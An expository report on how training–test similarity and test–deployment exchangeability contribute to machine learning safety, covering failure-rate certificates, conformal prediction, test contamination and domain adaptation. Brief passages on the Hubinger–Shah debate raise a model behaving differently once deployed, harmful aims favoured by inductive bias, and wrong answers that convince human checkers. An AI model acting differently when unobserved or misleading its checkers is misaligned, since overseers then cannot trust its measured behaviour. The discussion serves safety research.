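# What Training–Test Similarity and Test–Deployment Exchangeability Each Contribute to Machine Learning Safety

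## The claim and the terms needed to state it

Machine learning makes software from examples. A developer collects cases of some task, such as photographs paired with the names of the dog breeds in them, and an algorithm adjusts the internal numbers of a program until its answers fit the examples. The finished program, called the model, then handles cases that nobody has labelled. Much of the theory about when this works assumes that the training examples, the test examples and the cases that arise in real use all come from the same probability distribution.

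In 2020, two AI safety researchers, Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah, debated a proposal by a third, Paul Christiano, on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical work on AI safety. They came to agree on a more general claim, that similarity between training and test data makes a model perform well, while a match between test and deployment data is what lets anyone rely on the measured result. If that is right, a developer can find out how often a model will fail without knowing much about where its training data came from.

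### Datasets, i.i.d. and exchangeability

Training data are the examples a developer uses to fit the model. Test data are examples the developer keeps out of training and uses to evaluate the finished model (Hubinger and Shah call these "validation data"). Deployment data are the inputs and situations the model encounters in real use.

Training and deployment are less distinct than these definitions suggest. The LessWrong forum post *breaking down the training deployment dichotomy* gives some reasons to expect them to overlap. A company may use a partly trained model for important internal work while still improving it, and some models already interact with the real world during training, as OpenAI's web-browsing model WebGPT did. These terms still apply if we choose one version of the model and distinguish the data it has already received from the data it will receive next.

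The single-distribution assumption is usually abbreviated i.i.d., for independent and identically distributed. Each example is drawn separately from the same distribution, so if you already know the distribution, seeing some examples doesn't help you predict the others. Doubts about this assumption are as old as probability theory. *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* (2025) cites Leibniz's complaint, in letters to Bernoulli, that causes change over time and probabilities change with them.

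Exchangeability is a weaker condition. Write $Z_i$ for the $i$-th case, meaning an input together with its correct answer. The cases $Z_1, \dots, Z_n$ are exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged, that is, if

$$(Z_1, \dots, Z_n) \;\text{ and }\; (Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$$

have the same distribution for every reordering $\sigma$. Independent draws from one distribution always pass this test. The reverse does not hold, and a small example shows why.

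Suppose a model will face ten questions and would get two of them wrong. An auditor picks one question at random, sets it aside, and picks another. The chance of drawing a failure and then a success is 2/10 × 8/9 = 16/90. The chance of drawing a success and then a failure is 8/10 × 2/9, which is also 16/90. The two draws are exchangeable because their order doesn't affect the probability. But they are not independent. The second draw is a failure with probability 2/10 if the auditor has not looked at the first, but only 1/9 if the first was a failure. *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) makes the same point for two cases from a population of $N$, where the sequences AB and BA each have probability $1/N \times 1/(N-1)$. Exchangeable cases share one distribution, as *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024)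 notes, and they can be dependent as long as every ordering of the same outcomes is equally likely.

Dependence can also come from ignorance. Averaging several i.i.d. distributions usually gives cases that are exchangeable but dependent (Shafer and Vovk, 2007, *A tutorial on conformal prediction*). For example, a developer may think it equally likely that a model fails on 10% of cases or on 90%. Before any test, the developer's probability of failure on a given case is 50%. After one observed failure, the probability of failure on the next case rises to 82%, because the 90% hypothesis has become more credible. De Finetti's theorem shows that every infinite exchangeable sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, which is why *Randomness, exchangeability, and conformal prediction* treats the i.i.d. and exchangeability assumptions as equivalent for infinite sequences. This equivalence does not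 hold for finite pools, as the ten questions show.

Exchangeability is attractive for safety work because people can create it by random sampling. If a random number generator chooses which cases a human will check from the whole pool a model is going to face, the checked and unchecked cases are exchangeable by construction. This holds without any assumptions about how the pool arose, even if it contains trends, near-duplicates and clusters.

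Training–test similarity means that the training distribution is close to the test distribution. Test–deployment exchangeability means that swapping test cases with deployment cases would not change their joint distribution.

Training–test similarity and test–deployment exchangeability are easy to confuse because they usually occur together. If test and deployment cases share one distribution, the training distribution is exactly as far from the deployment distribution as it is from the test distribution, so training–test similarity is the same as training–deployment similarity. A developer who shuffles one large dataset and splits it into training and test sets gets both relations at once, assuming real users behave like the dataset, and cannot tell what each contributed.

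To tell training–test similarity and test–deployment exchangeability apart, one has to look at cases where only one of them holds. For example, a dog-breed classifier might be trained on photographs in which every husky is on snow, while its users also send pictures of huskies on grass. If the developer tests it on more snow pictures, the score will probably be high but will give little idea of how the classifier does on grass. If the developer instead tests it on a random sample of what users send, the score may be terrible, but it will reflect how well the classifier works for them.

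### Christiano's proposal

In *Learning the prior*, Paul Christiano (2020) starts with a dataset D of questions with known answers, such as forecasts from the last few years, and a new set D* of questions about the coming years. The usual method is to fit a model on D and run it on D*. Christiano worries that D leaves many of the answers to D* open, so the model's predictions also depend on which solutions the training method favours. An ordinary neural network may favour the solution with the smallest weights, or the one the optimiser finds most easily. These accidental preferences act as a prior, an initial assumption about which hypotheses are likely, and Christiano sees no reason for them to match what a sensible person would conclude from D.

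If both datasets are small, the remedy is for a person to read all of D, learn from it and forecast every question in D*, without machine learning. If D* is too large for that, the developer pays people to forecast a random selection of its questions, trains a model to predict what those people would say, and uses the model to answer the rest. People have already generalized from past to future, so the model only has to imitate them on questions drawn from the same pool as its training examples.

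The harder case is a D so large that no person can read it. Here Christiano adds a text, Z, containing a few pages of background: trends, rough estimates, rules for extrapolating. People judge how plausible Z is on its face, and they also forecast individual questions while taking Z as given. A model $f$ learns to predict those conditional forecasts. The developer then searches for the text Z* that maximises

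$$\log \text{Prior}(Z) + \sum_{(x,y) \in D} \log f(y \mid x, Z),$$

so that the winning text is both believable to people and good at accounting for the historical record. No person ever has to think about more than one data point at a time. Finally, people holding Z* forecast a random sample of D*, and a model learns to imitate them there. Shah later offered a toy version. D is the daily count of new COVID cases for the past fortnight, D* is the next fortnight, and Z* might be a one-line formula for exponential growth since 17 February.

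Readers questioned the claim that generalisation now came entirely from human beliefs. ESRogs asked whether the strange prior had only moved one step along, since a network still has to guess what people would say about questions they never saw. Christiano answered that the developer can draw as many samples from D* as needed, and that neural networks do fine under those conditions. Another commenter observed that two different network architectures trained on the same human forecasts would almost surely disagree somewhere, and that the disagreement can only come from the architectures. Christiano had by then narrowed the claim to say that people supply the generalisation from one distribution to another, while the network still has to generalise within a distribution. Christiano also granted that the scheme bounds only average quality, so failures too rare to appear in a sample remain a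 separate problem.

Drawing questions at random from D* has two effects, and the rest of this report depends on distinguishing them. It gives the developer training examples that resemble deployment, and it lets the developer hold back some answers to compare with the model's. Christiano's post emphasizes the training examples, while Hubinger's reply emphasizes the comparison.

### Inductive bias and verifiability

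Hubinger started with two benefits of i.i.d. data. With enough training on them, the model ends up with the desired behaviour. Well before that point, performance in testing and in deployment will be similar, so a developer can use the frequency of catastrophic behaviour in the test data to bound its probability in use. Both benefits disappear outside the training distribution, where a model with zero training error can still do anything. What it does there depends on the inductive bias of the training method, which is the method's tendency to prefer some of the rules that fit the data over others. In the husky example, "a large, fluffy, wolf-like dog" and "white pixels in the bottom half of the picture" fit the training photographs equally well. Only the inductive bias determines which rule the network learns, and it may well be the one about white pixels.

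Hubinger then qualified this by pointing out that, for any training set and any new example outside it, some distribution could have produced the training set and gives the new example whatever probability one likes. So even when the new example comes from the same source, the training data alone cannot guarantee a good answer. This is a form of the no-free-lunch theorem, by which no learning algorithm can do well on every possible problem without strong assumptions. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) attributes the success of neural networks in practice to inductive biases that suit the problems people care about, which share a great deal of structure. Nearly all conceivable datasets, by contrast, are close to incompressible noise. Similar training data therefore help only when the learner also has a suitable inductive bias.

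Shah doubted that any of this mattered for safety. If the no-free-lunch theorem did cause problems in practice, Shah wrote, the model would do badly in validation and nobody would deploy it. This is an early form of the later claim, since it treats the test as a working safeguard even when learning has failed completely. Hubinger, by contrast, worried that a bad enough inductive bias might favour models with harmful aims of their own, and that matching the data would not remove that bias.

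Hubinger also doubted that training and deployment data can ever be strictly i.i.d., if only because a model might behave differently once released. He saw the real benefit of Christiano's scheme as "verifiability", meaning that for any answer the model gives, someone can ask a person who has Z what the correct answer should have been. Checking answers at random times gives a representative sample of the model's average behaviour. Some training schemes don't allow such checks. In imitative amplification, where a model learns to imitate a person who can consult copies of that same model, the ideal answer either takes far too much computation to find or depends on the model being checked.

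### The comment thread

Shah was not convinced that verifiability was new, and asked how randomly checking a model's predictions differs from evaluating it on a validation set. Hubinger replied that the checks work even when training and deployment data are detectably different, as long as the choice of what to check is random. Shah agreed, but thought machine learning already had words for what Hubinger had described, which was randomly splitting the deployment data into a part to check and a part to predict, then applying the ordinary i.i.d. theorem to the two parts. (Shah now leads work on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence at Google DeepMind, according to Wiblin's introduction to an interview recorded in December 2025.)

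On this point Shah seems to have been right. Random checking of deployment cases is a way of producing test–deployment exchangeability, and the resulting guarantee is the familiar one. But the argument over names brought out what Hubinger thought was interesting, namely how much one can drop. The textbook condition covers training, test and deployment data together, and the guarantee uses only the match between test and deployment. Shah agreed, and added that in practice one still wants training data from the same distribution, because that is what makes validation performance high. Then came the short version. "Training/validation i.i.d. is about capabilities," Shah wrote, while "validation/deployment i.i.d. is about safety." Hubinger's answer was "Yep—agreed." (The line is Shah's. It replies directly to Hubinger's point, and a note that Hubinger added to the original post describes the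 thread as a conversation with Rohin.)

One part of verifiability does go beyond i.i.d. sampling. Hubinger suggested that a checker could sometimes rely on a justification supplied by the model instead of producing the correct answer independently. If the justification convinces the checker that the correct procedure would have given the same answer, that is as good as a comparison with ground truth. Checking this way is never harder than answering from scratch, since the checker could always work out the answer and compare, and it may be much easier. The checker could also reject answers whose justification depended on something irrelevant, such as the date or how hungry the human forecaster was.

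Shah objected that this assumes people are convinced only of true things. Hubinger conceded the concern and pointed out that debate, a method in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, already depends on much the same assumption. The difficulty is easy to state in probabilities:

$$P(\text{wrong}) \le P(\text{unconvincing}) + P(\text{wrong but convincing}).$$

Random checks can estimate how often the model's justifications fail to convince a checker. Estimating how often a wrong answer convinces the checker also requires an independent source of truth, even when test and deployment cases are exchangeable.

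### Two propositions

Shah's sentence is a good slogan, but it uses "capabilities" and "safety" loosely. A trustworthy finding that a medical model gives dangerous advice in a third of cases does not make the model safe. If training on realistic cases reduces that rate to one in a thousand, the model is surely safer, even though the improvement came from the "capabilities" side. The claim is easier to examine as two propositions about a certificate, meaning a statistical upper bound on a model's failure rate with a stated confidence level and assumptions.

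*A certificate does not require training–test similarity.* If the test cases are exchangeable with the deployment cases, and someone can tell which answers are failures, then counting a fixed model's failures on the test gives a valid bound on its failures in deployment, however its developer trained it. This is a mathematical claim, and it would be refuted by a bound of this kind that becomes invalid when only the training distribution changes.

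*Similarity is what makes the certified failure rate low.* Among models with equally valid certificates, those whose training data lay closer to the test distribution should fail less often. This claim is empirical and more open to counterevidence. Hubinger's own example of generalisation counts against its strongest reading. OpenAI trained the language model GPT-3 to predict text from the web, and people then used it as the narrator of a fantasy game, AI Dungeon, where it performed rather well even though their requests looked quite unlike ordinary web pages.

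## How a held-out test bounds a failure rate

The claim that a certificate does not require training–test similarity has a short proof. Fix a model, and let $p$ be the unknown probability that it fails on a case from the deployment distribution. A tester draws $n$ cases independently from that distribution and checks the model's answer to each. Every case then works like the toss of a coin that lands on "failure" with probability $p$, so the number of failures $K$ has a binomial distribution:

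$$P_p(K \le k) = \sum_{i=0}^{k} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}.$$

The training data do not appear in this formula. They helped determine $p$, but $p$ is fixed once the developer stops changing the model, and the tester can bound it without knowing how the model was trained.

Suppose the tester counts $k$ failures. Some values of $p$ are so high that a result this good would have been a fluke. The tester rules out every $p$ for which the chance of $k$ or fewer failures is below 5%, and the largest value left is the upper bound:

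$$U = \max\{\,p : P_p(K \le k) \ge 0.05\,\}.$$

The tester wrongly rules out the true $p$ only when the result is among the luckiest 5% of possible tests, so if many testers follow this procedure, at most about one in twenty gets a bound that is too low. *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) proves this for every classifier and every distribution. It describes the test as a game between a learner and a verifier. The learner commits to a classifier, then the verifier draws fresh examples and calculates the bound. The learner never has to explain how it produced the classifier.

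When the model passes every test, the formula becomes very simple. The chance of no failures is $(1-p)^n$, and setting this equal to 0.05 gives

$$U = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because $-\ln 0.05$ is almost exactly 3. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean tests bound the failure rate at 2.95%, a thousand at 0.30%, and a bound of one in a million takes about three million.

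The choice of formula matters most when failures are rare. Many people report the observed rate plus or minus two standard errors, but Langford objects that this interval has zero width when the test finds no failures, as if the model could never fail. Hoeffding's inequality gives a simpler bound that is valid but loose, $k/n + \sqrt{\ln(1/0.05)/2n}$. For a thousand tests with no failures, it gives 3.9%, about thirteen times the exact bound.

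### A poor model with a certificate and a good one without

Suppose a children's hospital is considering a model that reads chest X-rays but was trained only on adults. The hospital runs the model on 1,000 scans chosen at random from those it now receives, has radiologists check the results, and finds 80 errors. The exact upper bound on the model's error rate is 9.6%. The model performs poorly, but the hospital now knows how poorly, and it can rely on this bound as long as it keeps seeing the same mix of patients.

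Suppose another developer trained a model on a huge collection of children's scans but tested it only on adults, where it made no errors in 1,000 cases. The 0.3% bound is valid for adults. If a tenth of the hospital's patients are older teenagers whose scans are just like the adult ones, we can conclude only that the hospital's overall failure rate is below 0.1 × 0.3% + 0.9 × 100%, or about 90%. This model may well be the better of the two, and a doctor who had to choose today might sensibly bet on it. Checking several hundred of the hospital's own scans would let the doctor rely on a measured failure rate instead.

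A developer who holds out those scans for testing cannot also train the model on them. Langford notes that for some learning problems, training on the held-out examples too would have reduced the true error from 50% to zero. Where deployment-like data are scarce, the developer has to divide them between the training set, where they increase training–test similarity, and the test set, where they support test–deployment exchangeability.

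### Ranks in place of coin tosses

The binomial argument assumes independent draws, but its bound also holds for the long-run failure rate of an infinite exchangeable sequence. By de Finetti's theorem, such a sequence is a mixture of i.i.d. sequences, and the bound holds for each of them. Conformal prediction, a method for attaching error margins to the output of any model, uses exchangeability directly. It produces a set of answers instead of one and guarantees that the set contains the right answer at least a chosen percentage of the time, such as 90%. The most common version, split conformal prediction, has four steps.

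1. The developer fits a model on any data at all.
2. On $n$ further cases with known answers, the calibration data, the developer scores how badly each prediction missed. For a temperature forecast, the score could be the error in degrees.
3. The developer sorts the scores and takes the $k$-th smallest, $\hat q$, where $k = \lceil 0.9(n+1) \rceil$.
4. For a new case, the set contains every answer whose score would be at most $\hat q$. For the forecast, this is the predicted temperature plus or minus $\hat q$ degrees.

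The guarantee follows from ranking the new case's score together with the $n$ calibration scores, smallest first. If the $n+1$ cases are exchangeable and no scores tie, the new score is equally likely to take any of the $n+1$ places. It is at most $\hat q$ exactly when it takes one of the first $k$ places, which happens with probability $k/(n+1)$, or at least 90%. With 99 calibration cases, $\hat q$ is the 90th smallest score and the probability is 90/100.

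The coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor. Imagine one model that usually misses the temperature by a degree or two and another that predicts 15 degrees every day. The first might get a margin of 2 degrees and the second a margin of 12. Both intervals contain the true temperature 90% of the time, but only the first is narrow enough to help someone decide what to wear. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* states the exact condition: the calibration cases and the new case must be exchangeable *given* the training data. The training data can come from anywhere. If the model fits badly, the prediction set grows, potentially without limit.

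Statisticians working on conformal prediction had separated the two halves of Shah's slogan well before 2020. In *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, Vovk (2012) asks that prediction sets be valid, meaning that they contain the truth as often as promised, and efficient, meaning that they are small. Exchangeability is enough for validity, but efficiency depends on the model.

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, found the same separation in practice. They built systems that warn drivers of danger and robot operators of failed grasps, and used conformal prediction to limit the share of dangerous situations that get no warning. A worse predictor of danger led to more false alarms but not more missed dangers.

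The work of Luo and colleagues also shows how a conformal guarantee differs from a binomial certificate. If a fixed warning system catches all of 30 dangerous situations, the binomial upper bound on its miss rate is still 9.5%, too high to certify a rate below 5%. Yet they can tune a system to a guaranteed miss rate of 5% with about 20 examples, because the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets the developer might have drawn. An unlucky set produces a system with a miss rate above 5%.

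A system's actual coverage can fall below the target, and how far it is likely to fall depends on the number of calibration cases. For a 90% target, actual coverage has a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points with 100 cases and 1 point with 1,000. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) recommends about 1,000 cases for most purposes. In simulations with 100 cases, *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) found that the average guarantee was a poor guide to the coverage of any one system. Vovk shows how to get a guarantee for a particular system by adding a safety margin, which is at most 3.9 points for 1,000 cases and 95% confidence. The resulting formula is almost the same as Langford's.

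Conformal guarantees also apply to one new case at a time, so failures may still come in clusters. Luo and colleagues note that clustering hardly matters to a driver who will face one dangerous moment in a lifetime. It matters more to a company with thousands of cars, which could all fail in the same storm.

### The test must be new to the model

All these proofs depend on a condition that Shah's slogan leaves out. In Langford's game, the learner must commit to a classifier before seeing the test examples, and in the conformal version, the cases must be exchangeable given the training data. The proofs no longer apply if the model, or the people who built it, have already learned something from the test cases.

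If a model stores the test questions with their answers, it makes no errors in 1,000 tests, and the formula gives an upper bound of 0.3% on its failure rate. That bound is worthless because the true failure rate could be anything, even though training–test similarity is as high as possible. Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, trained ordinary networks directly on their test data as a check, and got 100% accuracy on two image benchmarks and at least 98.9% on three language tasks. Developers call this contamination, and it can easily happen by accident. A language model's web training data may include a published test and its answer key. A medical dataset may contain two scans of the same patient, one in the training set and one in the test set, even though all the patients in deployment will be new.

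The relation between training and test data matters for safety because the test's bound on the failure rate depends on their independence. The training data can come from the same distribution as the test data, if they are separate draws, or from a very different one, without weakening the bound. The bound is compromised when training uses the test cases or information about them.

Information can also leak through the choice of model. Suppose a developer has 100 models that each fail on 0.5% of cases, runs all of them on the same 1,000 test cases, and releases the best. Each model has a 0.7% chance of a perfect score. If their failures are unrelated, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 49%, and the developer would then announce a false bound of 0.3%. If the developer settled the list of models before the test, they can correct for this by dividing the permitted 5%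 error by the number of models. The bound after a perfect score then rises from 0.30% to 0.76% for 100 models, and to only 1.7% for a million.

The correction no longer holds when each new model depends on the scores of earlier ones. For example, an analyst who knows nothing about the subject could submit 101 classifiers that guess at random on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions, reverse the answers of any that score below half, and combine them all by majority vote. The combination would score about 60% on the test but still 50% on new questions. With 1,001 submissions it would score about 79% on the test, while the best single guesser out of 1,001 would score only about 55%. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine learning textbook, shows that for $k$ models chosen in advance and $n$ test cases, the gap between test score and true performance grows at most like $\sqrt{\log(k)/n}$.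 For models chosen in response to earlier scores, the guarantee is exponentially worse in $k$ and provides no useful bound once there are as many submissions as test cases.

### How much harm reuse does in practice

The worst case does not seem typical of the field's best-known benchmarks. Researchers have reported hundreds of results on the 50,000 test pictures of ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark, and each group had seen earlier groups' scores. *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* (2019) notes that the best models still carried over well to a new test set that other researchers had collected by the same procedure.

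Scores on the new pictures fell by 11–14% on ImageNet and 3–15% on CIFAR-10, another image benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues, summarising this work, attribute most of the fall to small differences between the old and new pictures. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) reports that models that did better on the old test also did better on the new one. If researchers had been fitting their models to the old test set, the newest models should instead have lost the most, because they had had the longest time to adapt. The paper's explanation is that different models make much the same mistakes, so hundreds of submissions give far fewer than hundreds of chances to score well by luck.

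Miller (2022), in *Validity Challenges in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, repeated the exercise for SQuAD, a reading comprehension test based on Wikipedia articles. New questions, collected by rebuilding the original process, showed no evidence of overfitting after more than five years of heavy reuse. Performance dropped sharply, however, when the passages came from sources other than Wikipedia. For these benchmarks, a mismatch between test and deployment was a much bigger problem than overfitting to a reused test.

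Fregonara and colleagues measured the effect of reuse directly. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks, each time trying 30 random combinations of hyperparameters, which are settings such as the learning rate that a developer picks before training. They chose the best combination once by its score on a separate validation set (here in the usual sense of data for choosing between versions) and once by its score on the test set itself, then compared the resulting test scores. Choosing on the test set inflated accuracy by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by about 0.7 to 1.6 points on a small digit-recognition task and a paraphrase-detection task. The top-ranked model was always the same under both methods. In nearly half of the CIFAR-10 runs, both methods picked the same combination, so the test score was not inflated.

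This is good evidence that ordinary tuning does not ruin a leaderboard, but it is less reassuring for safety certification. An inflation of 0.1 percentage points is trivial for a classifier with 95% accuracy, but it is a third of the allowance for a model with a claimed failure rate below 0.3%. The experiment also covers only one random search of 30 tries. Fregonara and colleagues say that methods that learn from earlier scores could inflate results more, and that their experiment does not measure how inflation builds up when many groups reuse a test set for years.

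The safest remedy is to use fresh test cases for the final certificate. *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021), another textbook, suggests keeping several test sets and using each one as a validation set after one round of testing. When fresh cases are too expensive, a developer can have analysts query the test set through a program that adds a little noise to the answers, so that each answer reveals less about the test set. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) describes an experiment in which an analyst used the test set first to select promising variables and then to score the finished classifier. The ordinary test set gave an inflated score, but the noisy version did not.

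### Certificates on unfamiliar machines and image generators

Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, measured what happens to certificates when exchangeability fails. They studied detectors that give each input a risk score, accept inputs below a threshold and pass the rest to a human. The certificate states, with 90% confidence, that the error rate among accepted inputs is within a limit chosen by the user. Because the developer tries many thresholds on the same calibration data, the valid methods divide the permitted 10% chance that the certificate is wrong among the thresholds, as one would when testing many models.

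Developers often take a shortcut and pick the threshold at which the observed error rate just meets the budget. With 200 calibration cases and a budget of 5%, the error rate then exceeded the budget in 49–73% of synthetic trials, even though the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The valid methods exceeded the budget in 2 of 3,000 runs on real data split at random.

Zhou and Wang then calibrated on some groups and tested on others. The two real tasks were detecting faulty machines by their sound, with seven types of machine including fans, gearboxes and valves, and recognising AI-generated images from seven generators. They also created synthetic groups that differed in several ways at once. The table gives the share of runs in which a valid method exceeded its budget, which the certificate allows in up to 10% of runs.

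| Data | Groups mixed at random | Tested on unseen groups |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic groups | at most 1% | 9–30% |
| Machine sounds (three of four scoring methods) | 0–2% | 18–26% |
| Image generators | 0% | 2–6% |

The result for image generators is milder than the paper's title suggests, since 6% is within the tolerance. But these are averages over random choices of held-out groups, and a real user has one particular set of machines. For machine sounds, nearly all the violations came from valves. With one scoring method, the detector exceeded its budget in 63% of the runs that had valves in the test set and in none of the others. For images, with a budget of 20%, the detector exceeded it in no runs where the test set had at most one of the three hardest generators, in 21% of runs with two of them, and in every run with all three. Whether a certificate transfers seems to depend mostly on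 whether the new population contains something hard that the old one lacked.

As a cautious fix, Zhou and Wang computed a threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest. This brought violations on the synthetic groups back within tolerance, but it also cut the share of inputs the detector accepted from 62% to 2% at a budget of 10%. It still gives no guarantee for unseen groups. Reweighting the calibration cases can do better if the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed.

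### When the data suffice for a certificate

Even with perfect exchangeability, a tester may have too little data for a safe model to pass. Zhou and Wang calculate that, for a detector that makes no errors on the cases it accepts, certifying a budget of 10% in their set-up takes 73 accepted cases with the exact binomial method and 380 with Hoeffding's inequality. They had only 200 calibration cases, so Hoeffding's inequality could not have certified even that detector.

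In *Available Guardrails*, Priye, Wang and colleagues (2026) use this to plan tests. A model passes if it makes at most $e^*$ errors, a number the tester can calculate in advance from the number of cases, the limit on the error rate and the confidence level. If the model's true error rate is $r$, its chance of passing is the binomial probability of $e^*$ or fewer errors.

Suppose the limit is 10%, the confidence level is 95% and the true error rate is 5%. The developer then needs 179 cases for an 80% chance of passing. If the developer wants separate certificates for fifty groups of users that all hold at once, each group needs 450 cases, or 22,500 altogether. If the true error rate is 9%, each of the fifty groups needs 13,407. The number of cases each group needs depends much less on the number of groups than on the distance between the true error rate and the limit.

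Good training therefore helps with certification, though it doesn't affect whether a bound is valid. It lowers the true failure rate, which reduces the number of tests needed to pass. Priye and colleagues saw this with an AI agent that calls software tools, which they let act only when its confidence score was high enough. They could certify it on all its traffic at a target of 70% correct calls, but on almost none at 90%. In Zhou and Wang's audit, the machine-sound detectors were so weak that the valid methods accepted almost nothing at budgets of 20% or less.

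### Subgroups, single inputs and unlisted failures

A certificate bounds an average failure rate, and the rate for a particular group can be higher. Vovk gives the example of a method with an advertised error rate of 5% that is wrong for 10% of men and 0% of women, and remarks that both could be unhappy with the advertised figure. Calibrating separately for each group addresses this, but it requires knowing in advance which groups matter and having enough cases from each.

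Vovk proves that, without further assumptions, dividing people into smaller groups cannot eventually give each person a useful guarantee of their own. If an input is a precise measurement, such as a blood pressure to many decimal places, the same value will almost never occur twice. The calibration data then contain no other case just like it, and the right answer at that point could be anything without affecting what the tester sees elsewhere. For numerical predictions, a method that guarantees 95% coverage for every individual input, whatever the distribution, must therefore give an infinitely wide interval at least 95% of the time. From test data alone, a patient can know that the model is right for 95% of people in some group they belong to, but not that it has a 95% chance of being right about them.

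Finally, the bound covers only what the tester counts as a failure. If the hospital's radiologists check only for missed pneumonia, then 1,000 clean results bound the rate of missed pneumonia, but the model could still be naming the wrong lung in every report. A tester can check for several kinds of failure at once by dividing the permitted chance of a wrong bound among them. With twenty kinds and no failures in 1,000 tests, the bound on each only doubles, from 0.3% to 0.6%. But these bounds don't cover failures that nobody thought to check for, however many tests are run.

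## What training on similar data contributes

A test on a hospital's own patients can show that an X-ray model trained on adults does badly on children, but it doesn't improve the model. According to Shah's slogan, the improvement comes from training data that resemble the test data. Researchers in domain adaptation, the study of how models trained in one setting perform in another, have worked out when this succeeds. They call the distribution that supplies the labelled training data (here, adult scans) the source, and the distribution on which performance matters (here, children's scans) the target.

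### A bound on the target error

Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved the best-known result. It applies to questions with two possible answers, such as whether a scan shows pneumonia. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers that the training method could produce. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \;\le\; \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \lambda.$$

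Here $\varepsilon_T(h)$ is the target error, the probability that $h$ is wrong on a case from the target, and $\varepsilon_S(h)$ is the same probability for the source.

The term $d_{H\Delta H}$, called the HΔH-divergence, depends on how differently two classifiers can behave on the source and the target. Write $\varepsilon_S(h,h')$ for the probability that $h$ and $h'$ give different answers on a source case, and $\varepsilon_T(h,h')$ for the probability that they do so on a target case. Then

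$$d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) = 2 \sup_{h,h' \in H} \left| \varepsilon_S(h,h') - \varepsilon_T(h,h') \right|.$$

If $H$ contains two classifiers that disagree on 2% of adult scans and 30% of children's scans, half the divergence is at least 28 percentage points.

The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error that any one classifier in $H$ achieves on both distributions:

$$\lambda = \min_{h \in H} \left[ \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h) \right].$$

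If some classifier in $H$ is wrong on 1% of adults and 3% of children, λ is at most 4%. It would be large if pneumonia looked so different in children that no classifier in $H$ could classify both groups accurately.

The proof takes three steps. Let $h^*$ be the classifier that achieves λ. Whenever $h$ is wrong on a target case, either $h^*$ is wrong too or the two disagree, so

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_T(h^*) + \varepsilon_T(h,h^*).$$

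By the definition of the divergence, moving from target to source changes the rate of disagreement by at most half the divergence:

$$\varepsilon_T(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h,h^*) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T).$$

And whenever $h$ and $h^*$ disagree on a source case, at least one of them is wrong:

$$\varepsilon_S(h,h^*) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_S(h^*).$$

Substituting each line into the one before gives the bound, because the two errors of $h^*$ add up to λ. The first and third steps both use the triangle inequality. With a source error of 3%, a half-divergence of 10 points and a λ of 4%, the target error is at most 17%.

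A developer can estimate the divergence without labels by training a classifier to tell adult scans from children's scans. The more accurately it does this, the larger the divergence. (Strictly, this classifier has to take the form "$h$ and $h'$ disagree", and finding the best one exactly usually takes too much computation.) Ben-David and colleagues also considered a more familiar distance, based on the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. Nobody can estimate that distance accurately from a finite sample without further assumptions, and it counts differences that don't affect any classifier in $H$.

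The size of the divergence depends on $H$ as well as on the data. *A Survey on Domain Adaptation Theory* (Redko, Morvant and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which the source and target overlap too much for a linear classifier to separate them, but a more flexible classifier separates them fairly well. The divergence is therefore much larger for the flexible class. Making $H$ more flexible can lower λ, because $H$ is then more likely to contain a classifier that is good on both groups, but it can never lower the divergence.

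### Why the bound is not a certificate

This bound supports the idea that similar training data improve performance. If the developer adds teenagers' scans to the adult ones, the divergence from the children's scans will probably fall, and so will the error that the bound permits. But the hospital can't use the bound to certify the model, because the hospital doesn't know λ.

Estimating λ requires labelled target cases because it depends on how often some classifier is wrong on the target. Redko and colleagues call λ and related terms in similar bounds "nonestimable", and note that quantifying them usually requires at least some target labels. But anyone with target labels can run the model on those cases, count its failures, and compute a binomial bound on its failure rate without adding a divergence term or λ.

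It doesn't help to estimate λ from the model itself. By definition λ is at most $\varepsilon_S(h) + \varepsilon_T(h)$, and putting this into the bound gives

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le 2\varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, d_{H\Delta H}(S,T) + \varepsilon_T(h),$$

which is true whatever the target error is. The hospital's doctors might still assume that λ is small, on the grounds that a good radiologist can read both kinds of scan. That is often a sensible assumption, but adult scans can't confirm it, however many the developer collects.

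Estimating the divergence from a sample also adds an error term that depends on the VC dimension of $H$, the largest number of inputs that the classifiers in $H$ can label in every possible way. Even for simple rules of the form "answer yes below some threshold", which have a VC dimension of only 1, this term is 19 percentage points with 10,000 unlabelled cases from each distribution and 95% confidence. Zhao (2026) notes in *From Approximation to Emergence* that bounds of this type can be valid but numerically loose for models that fit their training data perfectly, as many neural networks do.

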